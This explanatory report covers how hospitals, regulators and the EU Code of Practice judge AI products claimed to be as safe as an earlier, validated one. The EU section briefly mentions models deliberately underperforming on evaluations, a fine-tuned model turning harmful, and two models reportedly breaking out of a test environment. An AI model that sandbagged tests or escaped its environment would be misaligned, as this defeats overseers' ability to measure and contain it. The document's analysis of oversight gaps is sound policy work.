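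A company's reputation may be a poor guide to how a particular product performs. Epic's model for detecting patient deterioration performed almost exactly as the company had reported, but its first sepsis model fell well short of its reported performance. A buyer who had checked only the deterioration model and then trusted the sepsis model would have been badly misled.

A company's good record is still a sensible reason to prefer its product over another with equally good test results. A company that has been through several reviews probably keeps better files, and its handling of past faults shows how it may handle the next one. But a good record can't make up for missing test results, because it doesn't measure how often this product is wrong.

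The same distinction applies to companies that build on someone else's model. When a developer replaces its model with a newer one, it often points to the old one's safety record, and the FDA is still asking how it should treat foundation models inside medical devices. For the hospital's message assistant, a new model is a new component that has never sorted this hospital's messages, even if it comes from a respected developer. The hospital can rerun its saved test messages and review every urgent message that only the old version caught, but only if it knows the model has changed, so the contract should require notice of new versions.

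## The European rule for AI models judged similarly safe or safer

Harrison.ai wanted the FDA to let it skip review of its next product because the agency had cleared an earlier one. The European Union allows a more cautious version of this for the most powerful AI models. A developer can skip some of the safety checks on a new model, but only after comparing it with an earlier model and judging it "similarly safe or safer."

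The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning that the models' advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses this risk. It states the duties in general terms, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to spell them out. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues did so in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety chapter. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Meta and Chinese AI companies had not signed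 by January.

Before releasing a model, a signatory identifies its systemic risks, analyzes them with tests and other evidence, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, the signatory adds safeguards and starts again. The risks it identifies always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior. The signatory describes the results in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Appendix 2 of the chapter sets out when a signatory can do less.

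### Choosing the reference

The company first needs a "safe reference model". This can be any model that was already on the market when the Commission published the Code. A later model qualifies only if it has been through the full assessment, the company has judged its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report.

The company must also know enough about the reference, including its architecture, capabilities and safeguards. The Code presumes that a company knows enough about its own models, and about another developer's model if the company has everything it would need to assess that model itself, including the weights. Downloading an open-weight model would often not be enough, because developers rarely publish everything about how they trained it. Finally, the company must have no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference's risks are unacceptable.

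The rule applies to each risk separately, so a new model might count as similarly safe for biological weapons but need the full assessment for cyberattacks.

### Comparing the new model

The company identifies the new model's risks and describes scenarios for how each harm could come about. The new model can qualify as similarly safe or safer only if the company reasonably foresees no scenario that is materially different from those for the reference model. For example, if the reference model can only answer questions and the new model can operate a computer, an attacker could have the new model carry out a break-in instead of explaining one. The new model would probably fail this condition even if its test scores were the same.

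The new model must also score no higher than the reference on any relevant "light-weight" benchmark, within "a negligible margin of error". The Code doesn't define "light-weight" or give a number for "negligible". It lets the company disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.

The last condition covers differences that benchmarks may not measure. The company must not know of any difference in the models' design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially. A smaller model with the same skills as the reference model but weaker filters against misuse would fail. A model would also fail if the company had other reasonable grounds to think it riskier.

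The company has to allow for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge by including a "sufficiently wide safety margin". This matters because small tests are imprecise. Suppose both models take the same 200-question benchmark, and on 30% of the questions exactly one of them is right. The 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is then about 7.6 points. If the company treated any gap smaller than that as a tie, a smaller test would be easier to pass. The safety margin should instead require the new model to score further below the reference when the test is less precise. Getting the error down to 1 point would take about 11,500 questions, which is hard to call light-weight.

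### What the company can skip

For each risk where the new model is judged similarly safe or safer, the company doesn't need independent outside experts to evaluate the model before release. After release, it doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model is judged similarly safe or safer for every risk, the company can also stop sending the AI Office the updated reports required every six months for its most capable models.

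The company also doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report. The Code is less precise here, since it doesn't specify whether a model needs the status for every risk. A company could try to withhold the summary of a model that is similarly safe for manipulation but much better than its reference at cyberattacks. That would defeat the purpose of the summary, and signatories must interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

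In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the drafts, listed outside evaluation and published summaries among the Code's main advances over existing practice. He thought outside evaluation would address the old worry about companies "grading their own homework". The Code drops both requirements for models judged similarly safe or safer.

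The company must still send the AI Office a Model Report explaining how the reference and the new model each meet their conditions, monitor the model after release, and report serious incidents. It is less clear how much testing the company must do itself. The Code describes outside evaluations as an addition to internal ones and lifts only the outside ones, but Appendix 2 also refers to parts of the assessment that the status has "exempted and/or reduced". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, follows the more lenient reading, and its imaginary company runs lighter tests to confirm that the model stays within known limits. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the Code.

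### How the rule compares with a 510(k)

| | 510(k) clearance | Similarly safe or safer status |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The FDA, before the device goes on sale | The company, which justifies its decision to the AI Office |
| What the new product must show | It is as safe and effective as the predicate | It poses no materially greater systemic risk than the reference |
| Older products that can serve as references | Devices on sale before the 1976 law | Models on the market before the Code |
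| Another company's product as the reference | Allowed | Allowed only with detailed knowledge of the model |
| Products accepted by comparison as later references | Allowed | Apparently not allowed |
| If the reference turns out to be unsafe | The clearance normally stands | The company has six months to find another reference or do the full assessment |
| Public record | A summary, for most devices | None required |

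A medical device has to be at least as good as its predicate, whereas a new AI model has to be no more dangerous than its reference, which in practice means no more capable of causing harm. A model that does everything badly could easily qualify as similarly safe or safer, so buyers can't use that status to judge whether a model does its job.

This difference also makes an old AI model harder to use as a reference than a device from before 1976, since new models tend to be more capable and will outscore it. A company therefore can't use a model from early 2025 as the reference for its most powerful model today, though it could use one for a smaller, cheaper model.

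Even so, the Code does not require the older reference model to have been assessed under it. Claude Opus 4, for example, was on the market in July 2025. METR reports that Anthropic had added safeguards to the model as a precaution, because it might have reached the company's threshold for biological risk. Anthropic could perhaps still use it as a reference for that risk. This would be reasonable if the newer model had equally strong safeguards, but it would rely on the company's own earlier judgment that those safeguards were enough.

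### Whether small differences can add up

Appendix 2 seems to prevent the predicate creep that occurs with medical devices. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, unless it is older than the Code. A model judged similarly safe or safer has skipped part of that assessment, so it should not qualify as a reference, and the next model would also need a fully assessed one.

The Code does not state this limit outright, but one passage supports this reading. If a reference model loses its status, a company that takes the full-assessment route must complete the parts that the newer model skipped. This implies that a model judged similarly safe or safer has not completed the full assessment.

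The appendix on evaluations supports a looser reading. It requires outside evaluators unless the model is similarly safe or safer, which makes the exemption part of the assessment process. A company could therefore argue that its model completed every step that applied to it and is fully assessed. If the AI Office accepted this argument, chains could form as they do for devices. The stricter reading fits better with the Code's aim of reducing systemic risk, but the AI Office does not appear to have published guidance on the question.

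### When a reference loses its status

If a serious incident gives a company reason to think that the reference model's risks are no longer acceptable, the company must, within six months, find another safe reference model for the newer model or do the full assessment.

The newer model can stay on sale during those six months, but if the incident materially undermines the case for its safety, the company must update the model's report within a reasonable time. If the company finds that the newer model's risks are unacceptable, it must make them acceptable, for example by adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model. The Code doesn't specify who decides that a reference has lost its status. This is a weakness because the company will usually be the first to know of a problem and also has the most to lose by admitting it.

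### The case for proportionate effort

Siméon Campos, who founded the risk-management organization SaferAI, explained the purpose of the rule in a 2025 talk, *The EU Code of Practice*. A developer may train a large model and two smaller ones together and release all three. If the developer can show that the large one is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it should have "very few specific things to do" on the smaller ones. Anthropic, for example, would put most of the effort into Opus and much less into Sonnet and Haiku.

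This is the strongest case for the rule. The developer knows all three models well, and the reference model is the most capable of them, so testing the smaller models just as thoroughly would probably add little information.

The experts who led the drafting also had a practical reason for the rule. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the threshold of 10^25 calculations could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the most advanced. Without a way to do less for weaker models, companies and regulators would spend much of their time on models that add little risk.

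Proportionality is also a binding principle of EU law. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) suggests applying it to testing by starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding ones if the results are unclear or indicate a higher risk. Its authors include AI Office staff writing in a personal capacity.

Their example is a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. A cheap test called HonestCyberEval gives the model the sections of code that contain the flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, so testing could stop there. If the model does well, a regulator could require BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work, or CyberGym, which has more flaws and more realistic tasks but costs more to run.

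Outside evaluators are scarce as well. The Code already lets a company go without them if it has searched early and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. Evaluators often have limited access to the model, little technical information and too little time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that they need the developer's cooperation for access to future models, so they may feel pressure to avoid unwelcome findings. It makes sense to save these few evaluators for the most powerful models, and skipping an outside evaluation does less harm than it would if evaluators were fully independent.

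### Where the comparison could fail

Mougan and colleagues' argument for cheap tests works when a model fails them. Appendix 2 requires only that the new model score no higher than the reference, and both may score very high. If both get 97% on a benchmark, it may be too easy to separate them, and the new model could be much better at real attacks. Mougan and colleagues warn that a test provides little information when models already score near the maximum. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks, which should rule out those that have become too easy, but models improve quickly and the company chooses which benchmarks are relevant.

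A new model can also appear weaker than it is if the company doesn't try hard enough to bring out its abilities, or if the model deliberately underperforms. Either makes the status easier to get. The Code requires companies to guard against both in their evaluations, but no outside evaluator tests the model before release to check whether they succeeded.

The condition about "known" differences has a similar weakness, since a company that tests less will know of fewer differences. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, the model gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions. A benchmark of biological knowledge or hacking skill might not have revealed this. A company that fine-tuned its reference model on new data might honestly report that it knew of no dangerous change, because it had not looked for one.

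The word "minor" also leaves room for judgment. The company decides whether a gain in capability is minor and whether it materially raises the risk, and a company about to release a model benefits from a favorable answer. Companies also set their own criteria for acceptable risk under the Code, as Papadatos points out, so the reference model may have met a lenient standard.

Customers can't check these judgments as the AI Office can. A hospital whose message assistant runs on a model judged similarly safe or safer may find no published summary of the Model Report. It may also be unable to tell whether that status is the reason, since the Code doesn't require companies to announce it. The safety chapter covers models but not the products that other companies build on them. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, but these will not apply until August 2028, according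 to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

### Use of the rule and enforcement so far

No company appears to have said publicly that one of its models has this status. This is weak evidence that no company uses the rule, because a company only has to tell the AI Office, which must keep commercial information confidential.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order companies to correct problems (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company that wrongly claimed its model was similarly safe or safer would therefore risk a fine or restricted market access.

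On August 24 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55 of the Act. These duties include evaluating models, so the requests would be a good way to ask why a company did not use outside evaluators. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

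The EU's AI Office has limited capacity to check companies' claims. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, 高 reports. If the office learns of a break-in this way, it may also struggle to notice when a company mistakenly claims that a model is no riskier than its predecessor.

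Some companies' safety frameworks use another kind of comparison, which lets them push ahead with more capable models if a competitor releases a potentially unsafe one. At a meeting with signatories on July 17, the AI Office said companies should use these "marginal-risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Appendix 2 is stricter, because companies cannot choose a reference model they have reason to think is unsafe.

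The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and can issue guidance on its terms, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It could use that guidance to set a numerical threshold for "negligible" and to clarify whether a model judged similarly safe or safer can serve as the reference for another.

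## What purchasers can check and what they can demand

Customers can't see the reports that developers send to the AI Office, but they can test a product on their own cases. American hospitals are a well-studied example because they report in a national survey whether they run such tests.

### How many hospitals test their models

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues published one of the first national analyses of hospitals' use of predictive models in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, using a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% of the hospitals used these models, for example to spot inpatients whose condition might get worse. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 61% of those hospitals had tested their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups of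 patients. Hospitals tested billing models less often than models for inpatient risk. *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* (Fierce Healthcare) reports that the researchers suspected hospitals wrongly see administrative uses as less risky.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal brief, gives figures from the 2024 survey. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 82% had tested at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias. Fewer had tested all or most of their models, 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias, but these shares had risen from 63% and 44% a year earlier. Nong's figures are close to the earlier shares, so they probably also describe hospitals that tested most of their models.

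| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Tested all or most models for accuracy | For bias |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Small, remote ("critical access") hospitals | 59% | 47% |
| Owned by state or local government | 53% | 43% |
| Using the market-leading health-record software | 80% | 64% |
| Using other health-record software | 52% | 45% |

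The survey counts tests on data from anywhere in a hospital's system, so a rural hospital can answer yes because its parent company tested the model in a city. That test gives little evidence about the rural hospital's own patients if the model's performance varies between hospitals as much as that of Epic's sepsis model did. The survey also doesn't cover how many cases a hospital used, or what result would have made it reject the model. Another 15% of hospitals didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy.

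Using the same survey, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* that 47% of hospitals with predictive models checked most or all of them for accuracy, for bias and again after installation. A third did none of the three checks on most of their models, and 28% of that group were already using generative AI in their patient records.

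Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. Hospitals used it to write messages to patients (42%) and to run chatbots for patients (32%). The researchers give no figures on testing, so it is unclear how many hospitals check these tools.

### The acceptance test

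Hospitals have long tested other equipment they buy. When a new X-ray machine arrives, a medical physicist does an acceptance test, checking that the supplier has delivered what the hospital ordered and that the machine meets minimum safety standards. *ACPSEM position paper* (Ireland, Perdomo and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for Australia and New Zealand, distinguishes this test from commissioning, in which the physicist confirms that the machine is set up properly for patients and records baseline measurements.

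Staff then repeat a few quick measurements every month under the same conditions. Total radiation output, for example, should stay within 15% of its baseline. A physicist runs fuller tests less often, typically once a year, and repeats the relevant acceptance and commissioning tests if the hospital replaces a part such as the X-ray tube. The hospital has the same reason to test again when its message assistant gets a new model.

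The American College of Radiology (2026) approved a practice parameter, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, that advises radiology departments to run a local acceptance test before using an AI tool, keep a list of tools and versions, watch for declining performance and decide in advance when to stop using a tool. In the text it put to its council, the college also asked departments to agree on passing scores before testing, and manufacturers to warn customers before releasing new versions.

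However, the parameter is guidance, and departments can ignore it. The college also runs a recognition program for departments that use AI, but according to AHRA, an association of imaging managers, the program relies on departments to attest that they have acceptance testing in place. AuntMinnie's *SIIM* cites a forecast that the college will approve a formal accreditation program in spring 2027.

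An acceptance test is also harder to run for AI than for an X-ray machine. A physicist can measure the machine's output without patients and compare it with a specification, but a hospital testing a stroke tool needs scans with known answers.

### Predicting recalls from the public record

A hospital that can't run a test might look for warning signs in what the FDA publishes. *PROACTIVE-AI* (Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa, 2026) presents a dashboard that estimates a device's risk of recall from facts such as its manufacturer, its medical specialty, the number of patients in its clinical trials and the number of predicates it cites. It uses a series of decision trees, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones.

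Of the 1,302 AI devices in the study, 59 had a recall. The researchers held out 261 devices to test a model for identifying recalled ones. The test set seems to have included 12 recalled devices, of which the model flagged 10. It also wrongly flagged three others. Its AUC was 0.961, close to the maximum of 1.

The risk model's score probably overstates how well it predicts recalls. The records of recalled devices came from Lee and colleagues' earlier study, and the researchers collected the others from FDA sources. The two sets had different columns, and a language model filled the gaps, mostly for the recalled devices. The risk model could therefore have scored well by learning which set a record came from, without learning anything about recalls. Testing it on held-out devices can't expose this problem, because those records came from the same two sets.

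Even without this flaw, 12 recalled devices are too few for a precise estimate, since catching 10 of them is compatible with a true detection rate from about 52% to 98%. A buyer needs to predict later recalls from older devices, but the researchers split the devices at random. Their model also linked having fewer predicates with recalls, while Everhart and colleagues found slightly more recalls among devices with more predicates.

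The dashboard labels roughly the riskiest tenth of devices "high risk", which would be about 130 of the 1,302. More than half of the devices with this label would therefore have had no recall. A hospital should not accept or reject a tool because of this score, but it can use the dashboard to trace a device's predicates and then look up the manufacturer's recalls and clinical studies.

### Why a local comparison is hard

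To check the salesperson's claim, the hospital needs both Viz LVO and the Brainomix tool, and it may have access to neither. Comparing two products is easiest when one is replacing the other. The hospital can keep the old tool for a few more months and run both on the same scans, as Wong and colleagues did with the two versions of Epic's sepsis model. Otherwise it can look for a partner hospital that uses the reference product, or ask the seller for results from both tools on the same cases. Hosted AI models are easier to access because anyone can usually buy a few thousand requests, unless the developer has withdrawn the validated version.

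Most hospitals also have too few cases to compare the two tools. Showing that they perform within 2 points of each other can require about 1,180 strokes, even when both tools read the same scans. A hospital with 300 large-vessel strokes a year would need about four years to collect that many, and by then both products would have changed.

A small test can still catch a serious failure. Suppose the hospital runs the tool on 30 of its own past stroke cases and accepts it only if it finds at least 24. A tool with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass about 97% of the time, while one that finds only 60% of strokes on this hospital's scanners would pass about 2% of the time. But a tool with a sensitivity of 80% would pass about 61% of the time, so passing does not show that the product is equivalent to the validated one.

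Establishing the correct answers for test cases takes a lot of experts' time. *Construction and application of high‐quality development model for public hospitals* describes a hospital that tested its AI tools on 10,000 past cases. Two expert radiologists read each case, and a third settled disagreements. If each reading took five minutes, the first two readers would have needed almost 1,700 hours in total. The hospital then required more than 90% agreement between the tools and radiologists in a three-month pilot. Agreement can be a misleading measure for rare conditions. If 5% of scans show a blockage, a tool that never raises an alert agrees with the radiologists 95% of the time.

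Purchasers can check a tool more cheaply by comparing its output with the reports that radiologists already write. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry does this, using a language model to extract the findings from each report. It covers large vessel occlusion, and participating sites can compare their results with national benchmarks. However, a radiologist who has seen the tool's alert may be influenced by it, and, as the FDA told Harrison.ai, nobody notices a cancer that both the doctor and the software missed. Using scans from before the hospital installed the tool solves the first problem but not the second.

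Staff can check the message assistant by reading a random sample of the messages it did not flag. If 2% of messages are urgent and the assistant catches 90% of those, about one unflagged message in 500 is urgent. Staff would have to read about 1,500 unflagged messages for a 95% chance of finding at least one urgent message.

The contract may also forbid testing or publishing the results. Software companies have used such terms for decades. They are often called DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a University of Wisconsin computer scientist whose team published an unflattering speed test of Oracle's database in the early 1980s. Oracle then barred its customers from publishing benchmarks without permission. The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 limits gag clauses in contracts for federally certified health-record software, but many AI tools are not part of such software.

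Finally, each hospital pays for its own test, but the results would help every other hospital considering the same tool, so each has good reason to wait for another to do the testing. If 100 hospitals each have experts read 1,000 scans, they pay for 100,000 readings, and without a right to share the results, none learns from the others.

### What a contract can require

A buyer has the most influence before signing. Each of these terms deals with a problem that is hard to solve afterward.

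| Subject | What the contract should specify |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact model and software version, not just a product name |
| Changes | Advance notice, with access to the new version while the old one still runs |
| Testing | The right to test at any time and to share the results with other buyers |
| Evidence | The full test report behind each performance claim, with results for each important group of patients |
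| Remedies | A minimum score, and the right to a fix, a refund or a way out of the contract if the product falls below it |

On March 6, 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for American government agencies, proposed a clause for AI contracts that includes some of these ideas. According to *AI for Government* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the clause covers performance standards and how sellers handle changes, and it would take precedence over sellers' own terms of service.

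GSA substantially revised the clause in June to cover contracts in which a language model processes government data. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that sellers would have had to pass its requirements down to everyone in the supply chain, including developers who had no contract with the government. This matters for products built on someone else's model, because the vendor of the hospital's message assistant can't promise notice of a new model unless its own supplier promises the same.

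Will (2026) reported on October 1 in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA had issued the final clause as a "deviation", which lets the agency use it before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19 with some of the changes industry groups had requested, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.

*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy one feature of the final clause, the combination of notice of a model change, access to the new model and the buyer's own tests. Notice alone does little. Suppose a vendor tells the hospital on March 1 that it will switch models on April 1, but the new model is not available until that day. The hospital can't use the month to test it. If the hospital can use both versions throughout March, it can rerun its saved messages and object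 before the change affects any patient.

Zava also cautions that private buyers don't have GSA's bargaining power. A small hospital is unlikely to get a large AI company to rewrite its terms. But many American hospitals buy through group purchasing organizations, which could negotiate such terms for all their members at once.

The federal government's standard terms for commercial products have long let it test what a seller delivers and demand a repair or replacement at no extra cost. If that doesn't solve the problem, it can seek a lower price. These remedies apply to products that don't conform to the contract, so the contract has to define conformity. "Finds at least 24 of the buyer's 30 test strokes" is easier to enforce than "accurate stroke detection" because the buyer can check it in an afternoon.

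### "Brand name or equal"

American government buyers also have a clause for equivalence claims, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's "brand name or equal" clause, which dates from 1999. An agency that knows a suitable product can ask for that brand "or equal", but it must list the physical, functional or performance characteristics that an equal product has to have. A company offering a substitute must name the exact make and model, show that it has each characteristic, and describe any planned modifications. The agency doesn't have to search for missing information, and a company that doesn't say it is offering a substitute has to deliver the named brand.

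A hospital could ask for "Viz LVO or equal" and list a minimum sensitivity on Toshiba scans, a maximum time to an alert and a maximum number of false alerts per 1,000 scans. This improves on most equivalence claims because the buyer decides what counts as equal and the seller has to prove it.

A seller can still meet the clause with product literature, so a hospital should ask for test results on cases the hospital has chosen. A product can also match every listed characteristic and fail on one that nobody listed, as the pelvic meshes did.

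### A claim about accuracy in Texas

When a seller's numbers are wrong, deceptive advertising law may apply. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarized patients' conditions and treatment for staff. At least four major Texas hospitals gave it patient data in real time. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, where a hallucination is a statement the AI made up.

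The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated Pieces and alleged that its figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals. In September 2024 he announced a settlement, which he called the first of its kind. Pieces denied breaking the law and paid no fine. For five years, if Pieces advertises a performance figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor check the product. It must also tell customers about known harmful uses of its products.

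To show with 95% confidence that severe errors occur in fewer than one in 100,000 summaries, as the company claimed, testers would have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. A hospital could have asked how many summaries the company had checked, who had checked them and what counted as severe. The settlement requires the company to answer such questions in its advertising, but the hospitals could have had the answers before buying the product if their contracts had required the company to share the evidence behind each claim.

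The settlement shows that a precise number is easier to challenge than a vague claim, though it binds only one company and didn't establish how often the product was wrong. A seller who says only that its product is "as good as" a validated one gives an attorney general much less to investigate.

### Buyers, regulators or shared laboratories

Buyers are well placed to check products because they know their own patients, equipment and staff, and suffer the consequences of a bad choice. No central reviewer would have found that Michigan and Emory needed very different alert settings for the same sepsis model. But when checking is left entirely to buyers, much of it isn't done. In the survey, fewer than half of independent hospitals with predictive AI test most of their models. Nong points out that hospitals with few resources also tend to buy products designed for patients unlike their own.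 She wants policymakers to make sure that every hospital can evaluate its models.

Regulators can demand evidence that a seller would refuse to give a customer, and they need to review it only once. The FDA can also stop sales to all buyers, which no hospital can do. But it mostly judges a device at one point in time, on data the maker has chosen, and it doesn't regulate most AI products outside medicine.

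Regulation also fits some products poorly. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that Congress should create a separate system for AI that academic medical centers develop and use themselves, which would regulate it but not as a commercial device (RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*). Such a model has no outside buyer to question the developer's claims, because the same hospital builds and uses it.

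A shared laboratory could solve several of the buyers' problems. It could license both products, pool stroke scans from many hospitals and pay experts once to establish the right answers. In JAMA in December 2023, Shah, Halamka and colleagues proposed a national network of such laboratories for health AI. If ten hospitals that each see 300 large-vessel strokes a year shared their scans, they would have 1,180 cases in about five months. ECRI's planned laboratory tests for the FDA are a small step in this direction.

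The main worry is independence. A laboratory that depends on fees from AI companies has a reason to please them, and one run by a large hospital system may be judging products that compete with the system's own. Any such laboratory would also have to keep its test cases secret, or companies could train on them. And if most of its scans came from big city hospitals, a rural hospital would still not know how the tool performs on its own machines.

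If the FDA required companies to hand over their products and data, and a laboratory used them to compare the two stroke tools, each hospital would still need a local acceptance test, but a much smaller one. A small independent hospital would have to collect 30 scans instead of 1,180.

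## Alternatives to comparison with an earlier product

A hospital that tests a rival's stroke tool against Viz LVO still relies on Viz LVO being good enough. Some regulators and hospitals elsewhere limit that reliance by keeping the same reference permanently or publishing a pass mark. Others judge a product by its results in patients.

### One fixed reference: generic drugs

A company that wants to sell a generic drug in the United States does not have to repeat the original drug's clinical trials. It must show that its version contains the same active ingredient and gets the same amount of it into the blood at about the same speed. Typically a few dozen healthy volunteers take both versions at different times, in random order, and researchers measure the drug in their blood. The researchers then calculate the ratio of the generic to the original for total exposure and for peak concentration.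 The 90% confidence interval for each ratio must lie entirely between 80% and 125%. (The limits look lopsided, but 80 is to 100 as 100 is to 125.)

The whole interval has to fit within the limits, so a generic can't be 20% weaker than the original, as people often assume. Suppose a study has 24 volunteers, and each person's blood levels vary by about 20% between doses. A generic that measures 90% of the original has an interval from about 82% to 99% and passes. One that measures 88% fails because its interval starts just under 80%. For drugs such as warfarin, where a small change in dose can be dangerous, the FDA tightens the limits to roughly 90% to 111%.

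In 2009 Barbara Davit and other FDA scientists reviewed 2,070 studies comparing generic drugs with the originals, covering generics approved over 12 years. The average difference from the original was 3.56% for total exposure and 4.35% for peak concentration. The ratios averaged 1.00, so generics were neither stronger nor weaker overall. Because every maker compares its version with the same original, losses don't add up as they can along a chain of device clearances.

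The system has gaps. Two generics that deliver 90% and 110% as much of the drug as the original can both pass, although a patient who switches from the first to the second gets 22% more. If the original has left the market for reasons unrelated to safety or effectiveness, the FDA picks another version for companies to test against, and that version can be a generic.

Biological drugs come from living cells, so no two makers' versions are identical. American law requires a copy, called a biosimilar, to be compared with a single product that the FDA licensed on its own full evidence, so one biosimilar cannot be the reference for another. The comparison covers the molecule's structure, its effects in the laboratory and its levels in the blood, and has often included a clinical trial. In 2009 the Federal Trade Commission estimated that a biosimilar would take eight to ten years and $100 million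 to $200 million to develop, compared with three to five years and $1 million to $5 million for an ordinary generic. In October 2025 the FDA proposed dropping most of the clinical trials because laboratory comparisons are better at detecting differences.

The generic-drug rule suits AI products that have the same "active ingredient" as a validated one, such as a reseller's endpoint or a compressed copy of the validated model. The industry could agree on one named reference for each model and one published limit on how far a copy's answers may differ from the reference's. The Brainomix tool works differently inside from Viz LVO, and no simple measurement stands in for its effect on patients the way a blood level does for a drug, so testers would have to compare the two tools on patients' scans.

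AI developers also withdraw old models, often within a couple of years, so someone would have to keep a working copy of the reference, or at least its answers to a secret set of questions. Even a preserved reference goes out of date. In Feng's simulations, a tool compared only with the original could lose much of its later improvement and still pass.

### Published performance criteria

In 2019 the FDA opened the Safety and Performance Based Pathway, a version of the 510(k) in which the agency publishes the tests and passing scores for a type of device. A maker whose device passes does not have to test it side by side with a predicate. Because the law requires substantial equivalence, the maker still names a predicate, but only to show that the two devices' intended use and technology are similar enough for the published tests and scores to apply. For metal bone screws, the tests include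 how much twisting a screw withstands and how much force pulls it out.

Unlike ordinary comparison, the pathway keeps the pass mark fixed when a slightly weaker device is cleared, and it lets buyers read what the device had to achieve. But the FDA has written criteria for only a small number of device types, including urinary catheters, recording electrodes, MRI coils and soft contact lenses. For each type, it needs to know which properties make the device safe, and laboratories need an agreed way to measure them. Staff then have to collect enough data to set the pass mark and publish separate guidance, and all of this is feasible for a screw that surgeons have used for decades.

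Brainomix's goal, a lower confidence limit above 80% for sensitivity and specificity, looks like such a criterion. But unlike a screw's strength, a stroke tool's score depends on which scans are chosen for the test. A tool that finds 95% of obvious blockages and 70% of faint ones would have a sensitivity of 90% on a test set in which 80% of the blockages are obvious, but 82.5% if only half are. A published criterion for AI would therefore need a shared set of cases as well as a threshold, and someone to keep that set secret and up to date.

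### Access to a rival's evidence

European law also lets a maker rely on clinical data from an equivalent device, but the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation restricts this for implants and Class III devices, the highest risk class. If the equivalent device belongs to another company, the maker can skip its own clinical investigation only if a contract with that company gives it full, continuing access to the device's technical file. The device's clinical evaluation must also have met the 2017 standards, so a device evaluated only under the earlier, looser rules does not qualify. The regulation makes exceptions for familiar products such as sutures and dental fillings.

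Access to the earlier device's full file addresses a problem that the American system largely ignores. A 510(k) applicant usually knows its predicate only from the public summary, the label and whatever it can measure on a purchased copy. The full file shows how the earlier device was tested and which problems its maker found.

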